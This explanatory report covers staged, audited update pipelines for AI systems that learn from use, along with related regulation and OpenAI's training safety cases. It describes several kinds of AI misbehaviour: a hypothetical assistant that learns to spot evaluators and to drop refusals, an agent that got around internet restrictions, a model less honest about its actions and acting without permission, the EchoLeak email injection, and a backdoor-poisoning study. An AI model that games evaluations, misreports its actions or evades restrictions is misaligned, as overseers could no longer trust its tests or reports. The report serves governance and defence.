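# Delayed and Audited Learning Pipelines for AI Systems

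## What a delayed and audited learning pipeline is

A delayed and audited learning pipeline is a procedure that lets an AI system learn from its own use after release, but only in stages. The developer stores and screens new data, trains a separate copy of the model on the data that pass, tests that copy against the model in service, logs the decision whether to release it, and gradually releases the copy to users while keeping the old version ready to restore. Most published evidence concerns one or two of these stages. Tests of the whole sequence are rare, and none seems to exist for a large model that learns from its users.

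A language model is a network of simple numerical units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific body of data. In reinforcement learning from user feedback, the developer turns ratings, corrections or accepted suggestions into a reward, then adjusts the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The term "continual learning" is used more loosely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines it as updating a model's weights from deployment, while other writers include any method by which a model keeps learning without a full retraining. A persistent difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training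 overwrites what the network learned before.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights. Memory features don't change them either. They store notes in a separate database and add them to the model's input when they seem relevant. The difference between changing memory and changing weights matters most for repair, because a developer can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad habit from a model's weights. To users, both kinds of change look the same, because either can make the assistant behave differently from last week. "Update" here therefore means any change to a deployed system's weights, memory, prompts or tools that alters how it behaves for users.

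### Three regimes

Nearly all large language models in use today have frozen weights. The developer trains a model, then tests and releases a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Months later, the developer replaces it with another model. Feedback from users may well go into the replacement, but neither model learns while users are talking to it.

A second regime is the fast loop, which retrains and redeploys a model within hours. The coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). The weights don't change between updates, so there is always a fixed model to test, but very little time to test it.

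In the third regime, the weights change during use. Google Research's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input. Nvidia has published a related method, End-to-End Test-Time Training, in which the model continues to train on the text it is reading, according to S&P Global (2026). To the extent that the weights change, no one has tested the version that a given user uses.

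The delayed pipeline falls between the frozen model and the fast loop. Like developers of frozen models, it keeps training separate from deployment and releases fixed checkpoints, but it runs on a regular schedule and trains on data from live use. The line between it and current practice is blurry, since a developer that gathers feedback for six months, fine-tunes, tests and ships already runs something like a very slow version. The pipeline adds a deliberate wait before training may use the data, a pass mark that nobody can change after seeing the scores, and a record that outsiders can check.

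As of late 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said that it updates the weights of a general-purpose model from live use. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, wrote in December 2025 that no lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the second half of 2026, describes continual learning as still consisting of text files that surrounding software inserts into the model's context. Patel complains that the labs throw away their deployment data.

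The nearest thing to an exception is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. Musk promised weekly improvements, and the vendor Basenor inferred in a blog post, *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, that the company had adopted continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. The promise is weak evidence for continuous learning, because ordinary fine-tuning on a weekly schedule would look the same from outside. SpaceXAI has also bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so a frontier developer now owns a company with a working fast loop. Developers disclose little about how often they change their models, and one that fine-tuned on user conversations every month would have no obvious reason to announce it, so their silence is only weak evidence that they don't.

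### One correction on its way to a release

If an assistant holds 1 million conversations a day and its developer proposes one update a week, 7 million conversations take place between proposals. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would affect 100 a day.

On a Monday, a programmer asks the assistant about a software library. The assistant recommends a function that the library's maintainers removed in March. The programmer replies that the function is gone, names the replacement, and presses the thumbs-down button.

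**Buffer.** The exchange goes into the buffer, a store that holds new data out of training until the developer releases or rejects them. If the hold time is seven days, other users may report the same error during that week, or the developer may find that the account is one of several hundred that sent in the same false correction. Planting data like this to make a model trained on them behave as the attacker wants is called poisoning.

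**Screening.** After the hold, the developer's filters remove personal details and near-duplicates, and compare the claim with the library's documentation. The written correction is easy to check, but the thumbs-down is harder because it may mean that the answer was wrong or only that the user disliked it.

**Training.** The developer copies the incumbent, the model now serving users, and trains the copy on the screened data, usually with older material mixed in to limit forgetting. The result is the candidate, which no user has spoken to yet.

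**Gate.** The developer then tests the candidate against a pass rule fixed in advance. The test cases come from a holdout set, kept away from training and from the people who build the candidate. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), an account of a small pipeline for a model with 4 billion parameters, requires four checks to pass and counts an unmeasured check as a failure. To show improvement, the candidate has to win more often than luck would explain. The test groups related items into families, ignores families on which the candidate and the model it is compared with do equally well, and treats each of the others as a coin toss. Five wins out of five are enough, because the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32, below the 5% limit, but four out of four are not, at 1 in 16. A separate retention check allows accuracy on each earlier release's held-out tests to fall by at most five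 percentage points. For the programmer's correction, the developer would want some new questions about the library and many more about things the correction should have left alone.

**Ledger.** The pipeline records each decision, pass or fail, in an append-only ledger. An auditor can detect later tampering, typically because each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the record of a release lists the parent model, the datasets, the training settings and the whole gate report, and the software prevents the same release from being written twice. With entries like these, an investigator could establish a year later which update contained the programmer's correction and find that week's test results.

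**Staged release.** The candidate may first do a shadow run, in which it answers live inputs but users see only the incumbent's replies. It then goes to a small share of users in a canary release. At 1% of traffic, this covers about 10,000 conversations a day. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends automated criteria at this point for both accepting and reversing an update.

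If complaints or refusals move outside the agreed limits, the developer rolls users back to the earlier checkpoint. This undoes the whole update, including the programmer's correction, even though that correction was right.

Even with weekly training, the correction reaches every user after 13 days at the earliest, with seven days for the hold, two for training and tests, and four for the staged release. If it leaves the buffer just after a training run has started, it waits up to seven more days, bringing the total to as many as 20. A line added to the assistant's prompt could have fixed the same error that afternoon. This speed is an advantage of prompts and memory, but it also makes them a tempting way to bypass the gate.

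### Why evaluations expire

The argument for accepting that delay is that a test result describes only the model that was tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A government institute receives a model M, tests it, and reports on its abilities and risks, and M then goes into service. The report is useful because users get the same model the institute tested. If the model learns from its users, they end up using M′, then M″, and the report no longer describes the model in use.

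The Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months, and three things may go wrong.

The system's capabilities drift without anyone intending it. For example, it becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities after security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons.

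Most users who push back on a refusal are professionals with a good reason or developers who are merely annoyed. A model that learns from user satisfaction learns from these users to give way more easily. This takes thousands of conversations but doesn't require an attacker.

The model may also learn to recognise tests. Formal, systematic questions tend to come from evaluators, and a model that has learned this may be more cautious with evaluators than with other users. If so, the evaluation results would not accurately reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

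CodeBot is a thought experiment. The Initiative reports no measurements, gives no figure for how quickly an evaluation becomes outdated, and acknowledges that frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale. Some learned changes will be harmless. But the central point needs little evidence, because a test describes only the weights that the tester ran. How soon that description becomes misleading has to be measured, and it probably depends on the kind of update.

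Testing a live learner more often helps less than expected, because a learner that is probed continuously also learns from the probes and may learn to pass them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) points out that fixed benchmarks have another weakness. They predate the updates they are used to evaluate, so a test set from January doesn't cover an ability that the assistant first acquires in June.

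The delayed pipeline does ensure that users get the same checkpoint that passed the gate. Each approval lasts only until the next release, so the weekly example requires 52 approvals a year, each with fresh tests. If retesting costs more than training, a developer may prefer updates that leave the tested base intact. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes such a method, in which discarding the update restores the original weights exactly.

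A delay does not solve CodeBot's problems. A candidate trained on a week of user ratings can lose refusals just as a live learner can, and if the buffer includes evaluators' conversations, it can learn to recognise them. But with a delay, the shift arrives in one step, and someone has the chance to measure it before users encounter it. Losses too small to show in any one week's test can still add up over a year. The scheme also assumes one central model. Wilf-Townsend notes that if models develop according to how each person uses them, there will be at least as many models as users, and no single gate could cover them.

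### Three designs close to the whole idea

Several proposed systems combine most of these stages. They differ considerably in what an update changes and in how much of the design anyone has run.

*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a system that first edits the instructions, stored user preferences and tools around a model, without changing its weights. After each support session, a language model reviews the transcript and proposes an edit, which goes live immediately. The system then compares the average star rating over a set number of sessions before and after the edit. It keeps the edit if the average rose by at least 0.05 stars on a five-star scale and the rise is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the edit fails this test, the system tries to repair it once, and rolls it back if it fails again. Administrators can veto an edit during a review window,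 and the version-control system git stores the edit history. Once enough edits have accumulated, the system trains them into the weights offline.

This order is the reverse of a delayed pipeline, because users are exposed to the change before the gate tests it. The study is also a weak test of the gate. It had one operator, the author, who resolved about 0.30 support tickets an hour without the tool and 2.17 an hour with it, over a recent two-day stretch. Around 300 sessions produced 80 instruction updates, or fewer than four sessions per update. Costa's procedure tests one edit at a time, so the rating test seems unlikely to have had enough data to decide most of them. The operator, who reversed about a quarter of the proposed edits in the early phases, probably decided many of the edits by personal judgement. The system had version control, rollback, a list of forbidden commands and separate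 folders for each tool. Costa lists network isolation and mandatory unit tests for new tools only as recommendations for production, and gives no results for the stage that trains edits into the weights.

*MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026), short for Memory-Mediated Learning Architecture, emphasizes keeping different kinds of learning separate. The base weights change only in offline training. A small set of adjustable numbers adapts while the system works on one problem, and a bounded memory holds facts for longer. These last two have separate ledgers and separate rollback, so undoing a bad adaptation does not disturb the stored facts. Each event may replace one complete memory row or leave the memory unchanged, and a proposed row that fails its format, security or version checks changes nothing. Each row holds its content both as readable text and in a numerical form for the model. If the two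 disagree, the system quarantines the row.

That quarantine catches corrupted records, but it does not impose a waiting period on new data, and a false statement in a well-formed row would pass the comparison. In Zou and Donz's controlled tests, the memory operations ran correctly on all 300 held-out records in each of three runs. However, they describe the security and recovery rules as "formal requirements, not end-to-end validated mechanisms", and they claim no measured benefit for the complete system.

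*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities, contains the closest proposal to such a pipeline. It argues that companies should move from continual training to "governed continual release", in which every update would leave evidence that others can review, pass gates that people can interpret, and be practical to roll back. Signals from deployment would start each cycle, and each release decision would come with a log of changes and a package of test results, regressions and diagnostics. The scheme covers both model weights and the chain of dependent models that companies build on one another's releases, where a change at the bottom can break something several layers up.

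These are recommendations, and Jiang and colleagues did not count how many developers gate or log their updates this way. They examined the public documentation of more than 20 models for signs of their other principles, but left out release governance because they considered its protocols already clearer.

Two narrower systems have more of the pipeline running. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a loop that typically runs weekly, with offline regression checks, staged rollout and rollback, but it updates prompts and retrieval settings, not weights. The pipeline in *The Frontier Must Grow* does retrain weights, but it uses exercises that the model proposes and a code interpreter grades, without involving users. A weekly weight update drawn from a million conversations a day would combine the two approaches, and it has no published precedent.

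## Deciding which changes must pass through it and who approves them

A gate protects users only from the changes that pass through it. Before writing any tests, the developer needs to list every way the assistant's behaviour can change, and decide how much scrutiny each one should get and who should provide it.

### Routes by which behaviour can change

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* divides an AI agent (a model that plans and acts through software tools) into ten components. The model's weights account for only some of these, and the others include stored memory, tools, runtime safeguards and the channel through which people approve actions. The survey counts changes to memory and search indexes as learning, along with changes to the model itself.

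The most obvious way to change a model is through its weights, but these can be stored in more than one file. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains separately and loads alongside the frozen model. In a common design, the adapter adds two blocks of 4,096 by 16 weights to a block of 4,096 by 4,096. That is about 131,000 weights added to 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The original file doesn't change, so a check that compares only the base model's digital fingerprint would not detect the adapter.

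Several routes consist of text that the model reads. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words, and an employee with access can rewrite it in a minute. When the assistant writes its own memory, no employee makes the change. Retrieval sources, the documents and web pages that the system looks up while answering, can change even if neither the company nor the model does anything. In July 2025, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about the bot calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the company's explanation. xAI responded to this retrieval fault by changing the prompt.

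An AI system can also treat retrieved text as a command. The survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A developer can gate changes to the list of sources and the rules for using them, though not changes to the web itself. It can also keep dated copies of the most important sources.

Tools change what the system can do as well as the information available to it. An assistant that can send email is riskier than one that can only draft it, even if the two have identical weights. Outside companies run many of these tools and may alter them without notice.

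Reward rules and monitoring classifiers are easy to leave off the list. A new reward rule doesn't affect users immediately, but it shapes every candidate model trained under it, so it needs approval before training starts. Monitoring classifiers are smaller models that screen inputs and outputs and block some of them. At 1 million conversations a day, changing a classifier's threshold so that it blocks 0.3% of them instead of 0.5% lets through 2,000 more each day, even though the main model hasn't changed.

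A list like this will probably miss something. An easy check is to send the live system the same few hundred questions every night and look for shifts in the answers when nobody has approved a change. Answers vary by chance, so this detects only fairly large shifts.

### Two changes to Grok in 2025

An incident at xAI shows how an AI system's behaviour can change without passing through a gate on weight updates. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, such as ones about business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced xAI's statement, which called the change unauthorised and said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.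 "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote, in a passage also quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

xAI reversed the change and promised three things. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. It named nobody and did not explain how the change had got past the review. The Decoder pointed out that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier change. If both explanations are right, one person could still alter the prompt alone three months after the first incident.

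The July incident began with an ordinary software change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated what it called "an upstream code path", which brought old, abandoned instructions back into use. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Its engineers used ablation, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They traced the behaviour to lines that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to add hate speech to threads that already contained it.

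The fixes promised in May were poorly suited to this fault. Publishing the prompt shows people the instructions the company means to use, but the July code changed the instructions the model received. A conventional test set might also have missed the fault, because the worst behaviour depended on earlier posts in the thread and many tests consist of single questions. To catch it, a gate would have needed to run the whole assembled system on hostile threads.

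These are xAI's own accounts, and outsiders can't check them. In July a task force asked the company which checks it had put in place after May and whether the later updates had followed a different process (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

### Sorting changes into risk tiers

If every change had to pass the full gate, a spelling correction would wait as long as a new model, and staff would look for ways around the gate. Sorting changes into tiers reserves the heavy tests for the changes that need them. The worst answer to any of four questions sets a change's tier: how many users does it reach, does it add an ability, how quickly can the developer undo it, and does it weaken a safeguard? These questions are a better guide than the size of the edit, since the May change was to a prompt.

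The table applies this to the assistant with 1 million conversations a day. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any standard. The wait is the time between a change passing its tests and reaching all users. For new weights, it is added to the hold time for the data.

| Tier | Typical changes | Required tests | Approver | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Spelling fix in the prompt; new edition of an approved document | Automated comparison with the incumbent | One reviewer who did not write the change | 1 hour |
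| 2. Moderate | New instruction in the prompt; new retrieval source; code that assembles the model's input | The above, plus long and hostile conversations and refusal tests | Product owner and a safety reviewer | 1 day |
| 3. Major | New weights or adapter; new tool; new reward rule; looser monitoring threshold | Full gate on the holdout set, attack testing and a shadow run; for a reward rule, a trial training run | Release panel with nobody from the training team | 4 days |
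| 4. Critical | Removing a safeguard; changing the pass rule, the holdout set or these tiers | The above, plus a written risk argument and an outside review | Senior leaders, each with a veto; the board is told | 14 days |

The length of each wait depends on which faults it could reveal. If the developer first releases a change to 1% of traffic, it will see about 417 conversations in an hour and 10,000 in a day. In an hour, a fault that affects one conversation in 100 would appear about four times, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 would have only a 34% chance of appearing at all. In a day, the rarer fault would appear about ten times. An hour is therefore enough only for changes that are very unlikely to cause rare but serious harm.

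A developer can bypass the tiers by splitting a major change into twenty minor ones. One defence is to count the minor changes since the last full gate and run the full gate again once they reach a limit, such as ten changes to the prompt. Another is to have someone other than the change's author choose the tier.

The July change might never have been checked against the table, because its author may have seen it as software maintenance. To catch such changes, the release system could assemble the model's input for a few hundred stored conversations before and after every code change, and treat any difference in the text as at least a tier 2 update. The May change needs a different defence, because an employee who ignores a review process will also ignore the table. Only the release system should hold the credentials to alter the live prompt, and it should refuse any change without a recorded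 approval.

An assistant may write thousands of memory notes a day, more than any panel could read. The developer can instead approve the rule for writing them, including what a note may contain, whom it affects and how long it lasts. A change to that rule is then handled according to the table, like any other change.

### Separating duties and handling urgent fixes

The people who trained a candidate have usually worked on it for weeks and want it released. If they also choose the tests, they may pick the ones it does well on, perhaps without meaning to. Separation of duties gives training, testing and approval to different people, so none of them can complete a release alone. Costa's trial of instruction updates lacked this separation. The author was also the only operator and judge, so passing the gate proved little. Even a company of five can have a second person run the tests and keep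 the holdout set where the trainer can't read it.

OpenAI splits the roles at a higher level. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisers can't overrule the leadership, which also answers for revenue and release dates.

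Some faults can't wait for a panel. An emergency route should make it easiest to take steps that reduce what the system does. One engineer on call should be able to switch off the bot, remove a tool or restore the previous version without asking anyone. In July 2025, xAI noticed Grok's bad replies in the morning and began to investigate. If the 16 hours ran from 11 p.m., they ended at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept answering for at least three hours after the company noticed the problem. An engineer with authority to disable Grok before looking for the cause could have prevented most of that delay.

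Adding something new in a hurry is more dangerous. A hastily written prompt can do more harm than the fault it was meant to fix, so this kind of fix should require two people and a short automated test. It should also expire, say after 72 hours, unless it passes the tests for its normal tier. The developer may use the emergency route to restore old weights but should never use it to deploy new ones. The system logs who acted, when and why as it happens, and someone who took no part reviews the decision within a week. The developer should also count emergency changes, because if they make up one change in five, staff are probably using the route to avoid the gate.

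### Approval in advance

IT departments have long used a third option for changes that are frequent and well understood. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, calls these standard changes. Someone assesses the type of change once, and staff can then repeat it without a new approval. This is attractive for a system that retrains every week, because the approver considers the whole series at the start and later checks only that each update followed the plan.

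The most developed version in law comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, a rule that works poorly for software that keeps learning. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts.

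The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. These should be few and specific enough to test, and they must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states whether each change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will be the same on every device or differ between, for example, hospitals. A company that sells software for flagging collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might list retraining on images from two more makes of scanner, with the aim of catching at least 90% of cases on each.

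The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and check those changes. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For the X-ray software, the company would have to state where the new images come from and how it keeps the test images separate. It would also have to state what triggers retraining, which parts of the model may change, and what pass mark and statistical method it will use. For updates, it would have to state how it will inform hospitals and monitor results afterwards. If the retrained model misses the pass mark, the company records the failure and does not release the model.

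The impact assessment compares the device with and without each modification. It weighs the benefits against the risks, explains how the protocol controls those risks, and considers the combined effect of the modifications. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release changes that follow it without a new submission. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules, and a change to the plan will generally need a new submission.

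The developer of a general assistant could write a plan in the same form as one for a medical device. One entry might allow weekly retraining of an adapter on verified corrections about software libraries, with no new tools and at most a one-point change in the refusal rate. This would cover the programmer's correction from the earlier example, but not a general gain in helpfulness learned from thumbs-up ratings, because nobody could list in advance what that would change. A developer might try to approve this broader kind of learning by limiting its measured effects instead of describing its content. That seems workable for behaviour the developer already knows how to test, but it gives no protection against effects that nobody thought to measure.

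### The EU's rules and the problem of the fixed model

The EU's AI Act deals with planned change more briefly. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help set the price of health insurance. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

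Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV also requires the provider to describe the technical means that will keep the system compliant as it changes. This approach resembles the FDA's, but the Act doesn't break the plan into parts or specify how narrow the planned changes must be. In many cases the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider approves the plan.

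Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of people it recommended gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take measures against any that remain. For a delayed pipeline, this would mean recording which training examples the model had influenced.

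These duties don't yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. Most general-purpose assistants aren't high-risk systems in themselves and fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, so a weekly update to one usually wouldn't raise the question of substantial modification.

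Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning creates problems for such laws that planned exceptions can't easily solve. The EU Act and California's SB 53 both identify the models that need the most scrutiny by how much computing power went into training them. If a model can gain abilities through use, its training compute becomes a worse proxy for what it can do. Audits done before release also go out of date, as the CodeBot example showed.

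He also describes a problem of liability. A developer trains a model that doesn't discriminate by race, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent causes the harm but cannot foresee it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. AI companies are a natural target for regulation today because they mostly have both expertise and control, but learning through use could separate the two. Laws that regulate companies instead of individual models would not fully solve this problem, since they also focus on what a company does before release.

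Specifying changes in advance answers part of this argument. With a central pipeline, users can contribute data but can't change the weights, so expertise and control stay together. The plan also gives the regulator something new and fixed to examine and to compare each release with. Wilf-Townsend himself expects that regulators may look to how developers allow their models to change, and Article 43(4) already provides for some of this. Specifying changes in advance doesn't address weights that sit on a user's own computer and adapt there. It also depends on foresight, because a plan can forbid a dangerous new ability only if someone tests for it. Wilf-Townsend presents the whole problem as speculative, and allows that continual learning may never arrive or may turn out to be harmless.

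### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

These legal schemes mostly concern systems that are on the market or about to be. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed moving approval earlier by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a safety case, developers have to explain why the test results from a gate justify going ahead. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

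The timing reflected two decisions at OpenAI. The company had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and it had cancelled the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the cancelled model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is a real case of a developer rejecting a candidate model because it compared badly with the incumbent.

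The proposed documentation covers alignment training (teaching the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the details. Developers would review training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the grading so that reward hacking loses points. They would also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them.

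The approval procedure goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest press account. It describes a dissent report, in which a colleague who did not write the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is answerable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and staff must be ready to pause every affected run if a new finding undermines the case.

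Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than requiring a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a flawed case, and judged independently, at least one would block it 87.5% of the time, while a majority would block it 50% of the time. If each also wrongly blocked one sound case in ten, 27% of sound cases would be blocked. Reviewers who read the same documents and report to the same chief executive are not independent, so the real chance of blocking a flawed case is lower than 87.5%. The dissent report may help by giving them other material to read. thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't held at a single level of management. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

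The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out both internal use and public release. Of the items in the inventory, they cover weights and reward rules, but would not cover a change to a live prompt like xAI's. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it "may" review these decisions with its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee, so the group's role in any particular release remains unclear. If a model learned weekly, a developer could hardly write 52 full safety cases a year, and would more likely write one for the pipeline and check each update against its assumptions.

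## Holding and screening new data before training

A change plan can specify which data a developer may train on, but it doesn't sort good items from bad ones. The developer has to do that before training, while an employee can still delete a bad item from the buffer.

Holding data is useful mainly because some facts about a conversation become known only after it ends. A customer thanks a support assistant and closes the ticket, then reopens it later because the fix didn't work. A programmer accepts an edit, then reverts it two days later when a test fails. A system that trained on the first reaction would count both as successes. During a hold, the developer can attach the later event to the stored conversation and correct the label.

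Holding data before training also makes coordinated abuse easier to detect, such as several hundred accounts submitting the same false correction over a week. In its account of a poisoning study it helped run, the AI company Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data. A developer that trains on new data within hours of receiving it gives up much of this advantage.

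Finally, people ask companies to delete their data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter for engineers who work with personal data, explains that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. If a deletion request arrives during the hold, the developer deletes the conversation before any model trains on it. If it arrives later, the developer may need machine unlearning, a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular examples without retraining from scratch. These techniques are still being researched. The chapter also describes companies that retrain fully every month or year and make small updates in between. These companies can handle a late request more dependably by leaving the person's data out of the next full retraining, provided they know which releases used it.

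The buffer stores personal data, so its contents need an expiry date. A developer might delete anything it has neither released nor rejected within 60 days.

### Setting the hold time

Some outcomes take much longer to arrive than others. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using signals that included whether the user replied within ten minutes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, typically give feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. The researchers expect feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. It can take weeks for a support ticket to be reopened.

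A developer can measure the delay from old logs by finding which of the edits users accepted in some past month were later reverted, and recording the time from acceptance to reversal. Suppose that users eventually revert one accepted edit in ten, and that half of these reversals come within two days, half of the rest within the next two, and so on.

| Hold | Reversals already known | Bad edits among those still labelled good |
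|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| 3 days | 65% | 3.8% |
| 7 days | 91% | 1.0% |
| 14 days | 99% | 0.1% |

On these numbers, the first week removes nine-tenths of the false successes and the second week removes few more. Real delays probably have a longer tail, because some faults show up only the next time somebody runs the program.

The developer needs a similar figure for abuse. Suppose an alarm goes off when 100 similar items have accumulated, and staff then take two days to investigate. If a campaign sends 20 items a day, the alarm goes off on day five and staff block the campaign on day seven, just before its first items would leave a seven-day buffer. If it sends five a day, staff don't block it until day 22, when 75 of its items have already left the buffer.

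Keeping a fingerprint of each released item is a better remedy for this than a longer hold, since the attacker can always submit items more slowly. With the fingerprints, the developer can continue the count of similar items from week to week, then leave the 75 items out of later training, though they have already influenced earlier candidates.

The hold time should be the longer of the two delays, and the developer should set it separately for each kind of data. A correction that staff can check against a library's documentation might need only the time needed to detect abuse. Until the trip has happened, a thumbs-up on a travel booking is weak evidence that the booking was good.

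Holding data can also make it less useful for training. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier versions, then compared the results on live traffic. The newer prompts raised their measure of how much active users engaged by 10.6% relative to the older ones. With weekly releases and a seven-day hold, the data would usually come from a version that the developer has already replaced.

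### How little poison is enough

The choice of screens depends on how many bad items an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an assumption common in earlier work, that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. That requirement would make large models hard to poison.

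The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. They pretrained models (trained them from scratch on general text) in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, normally using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began like an ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

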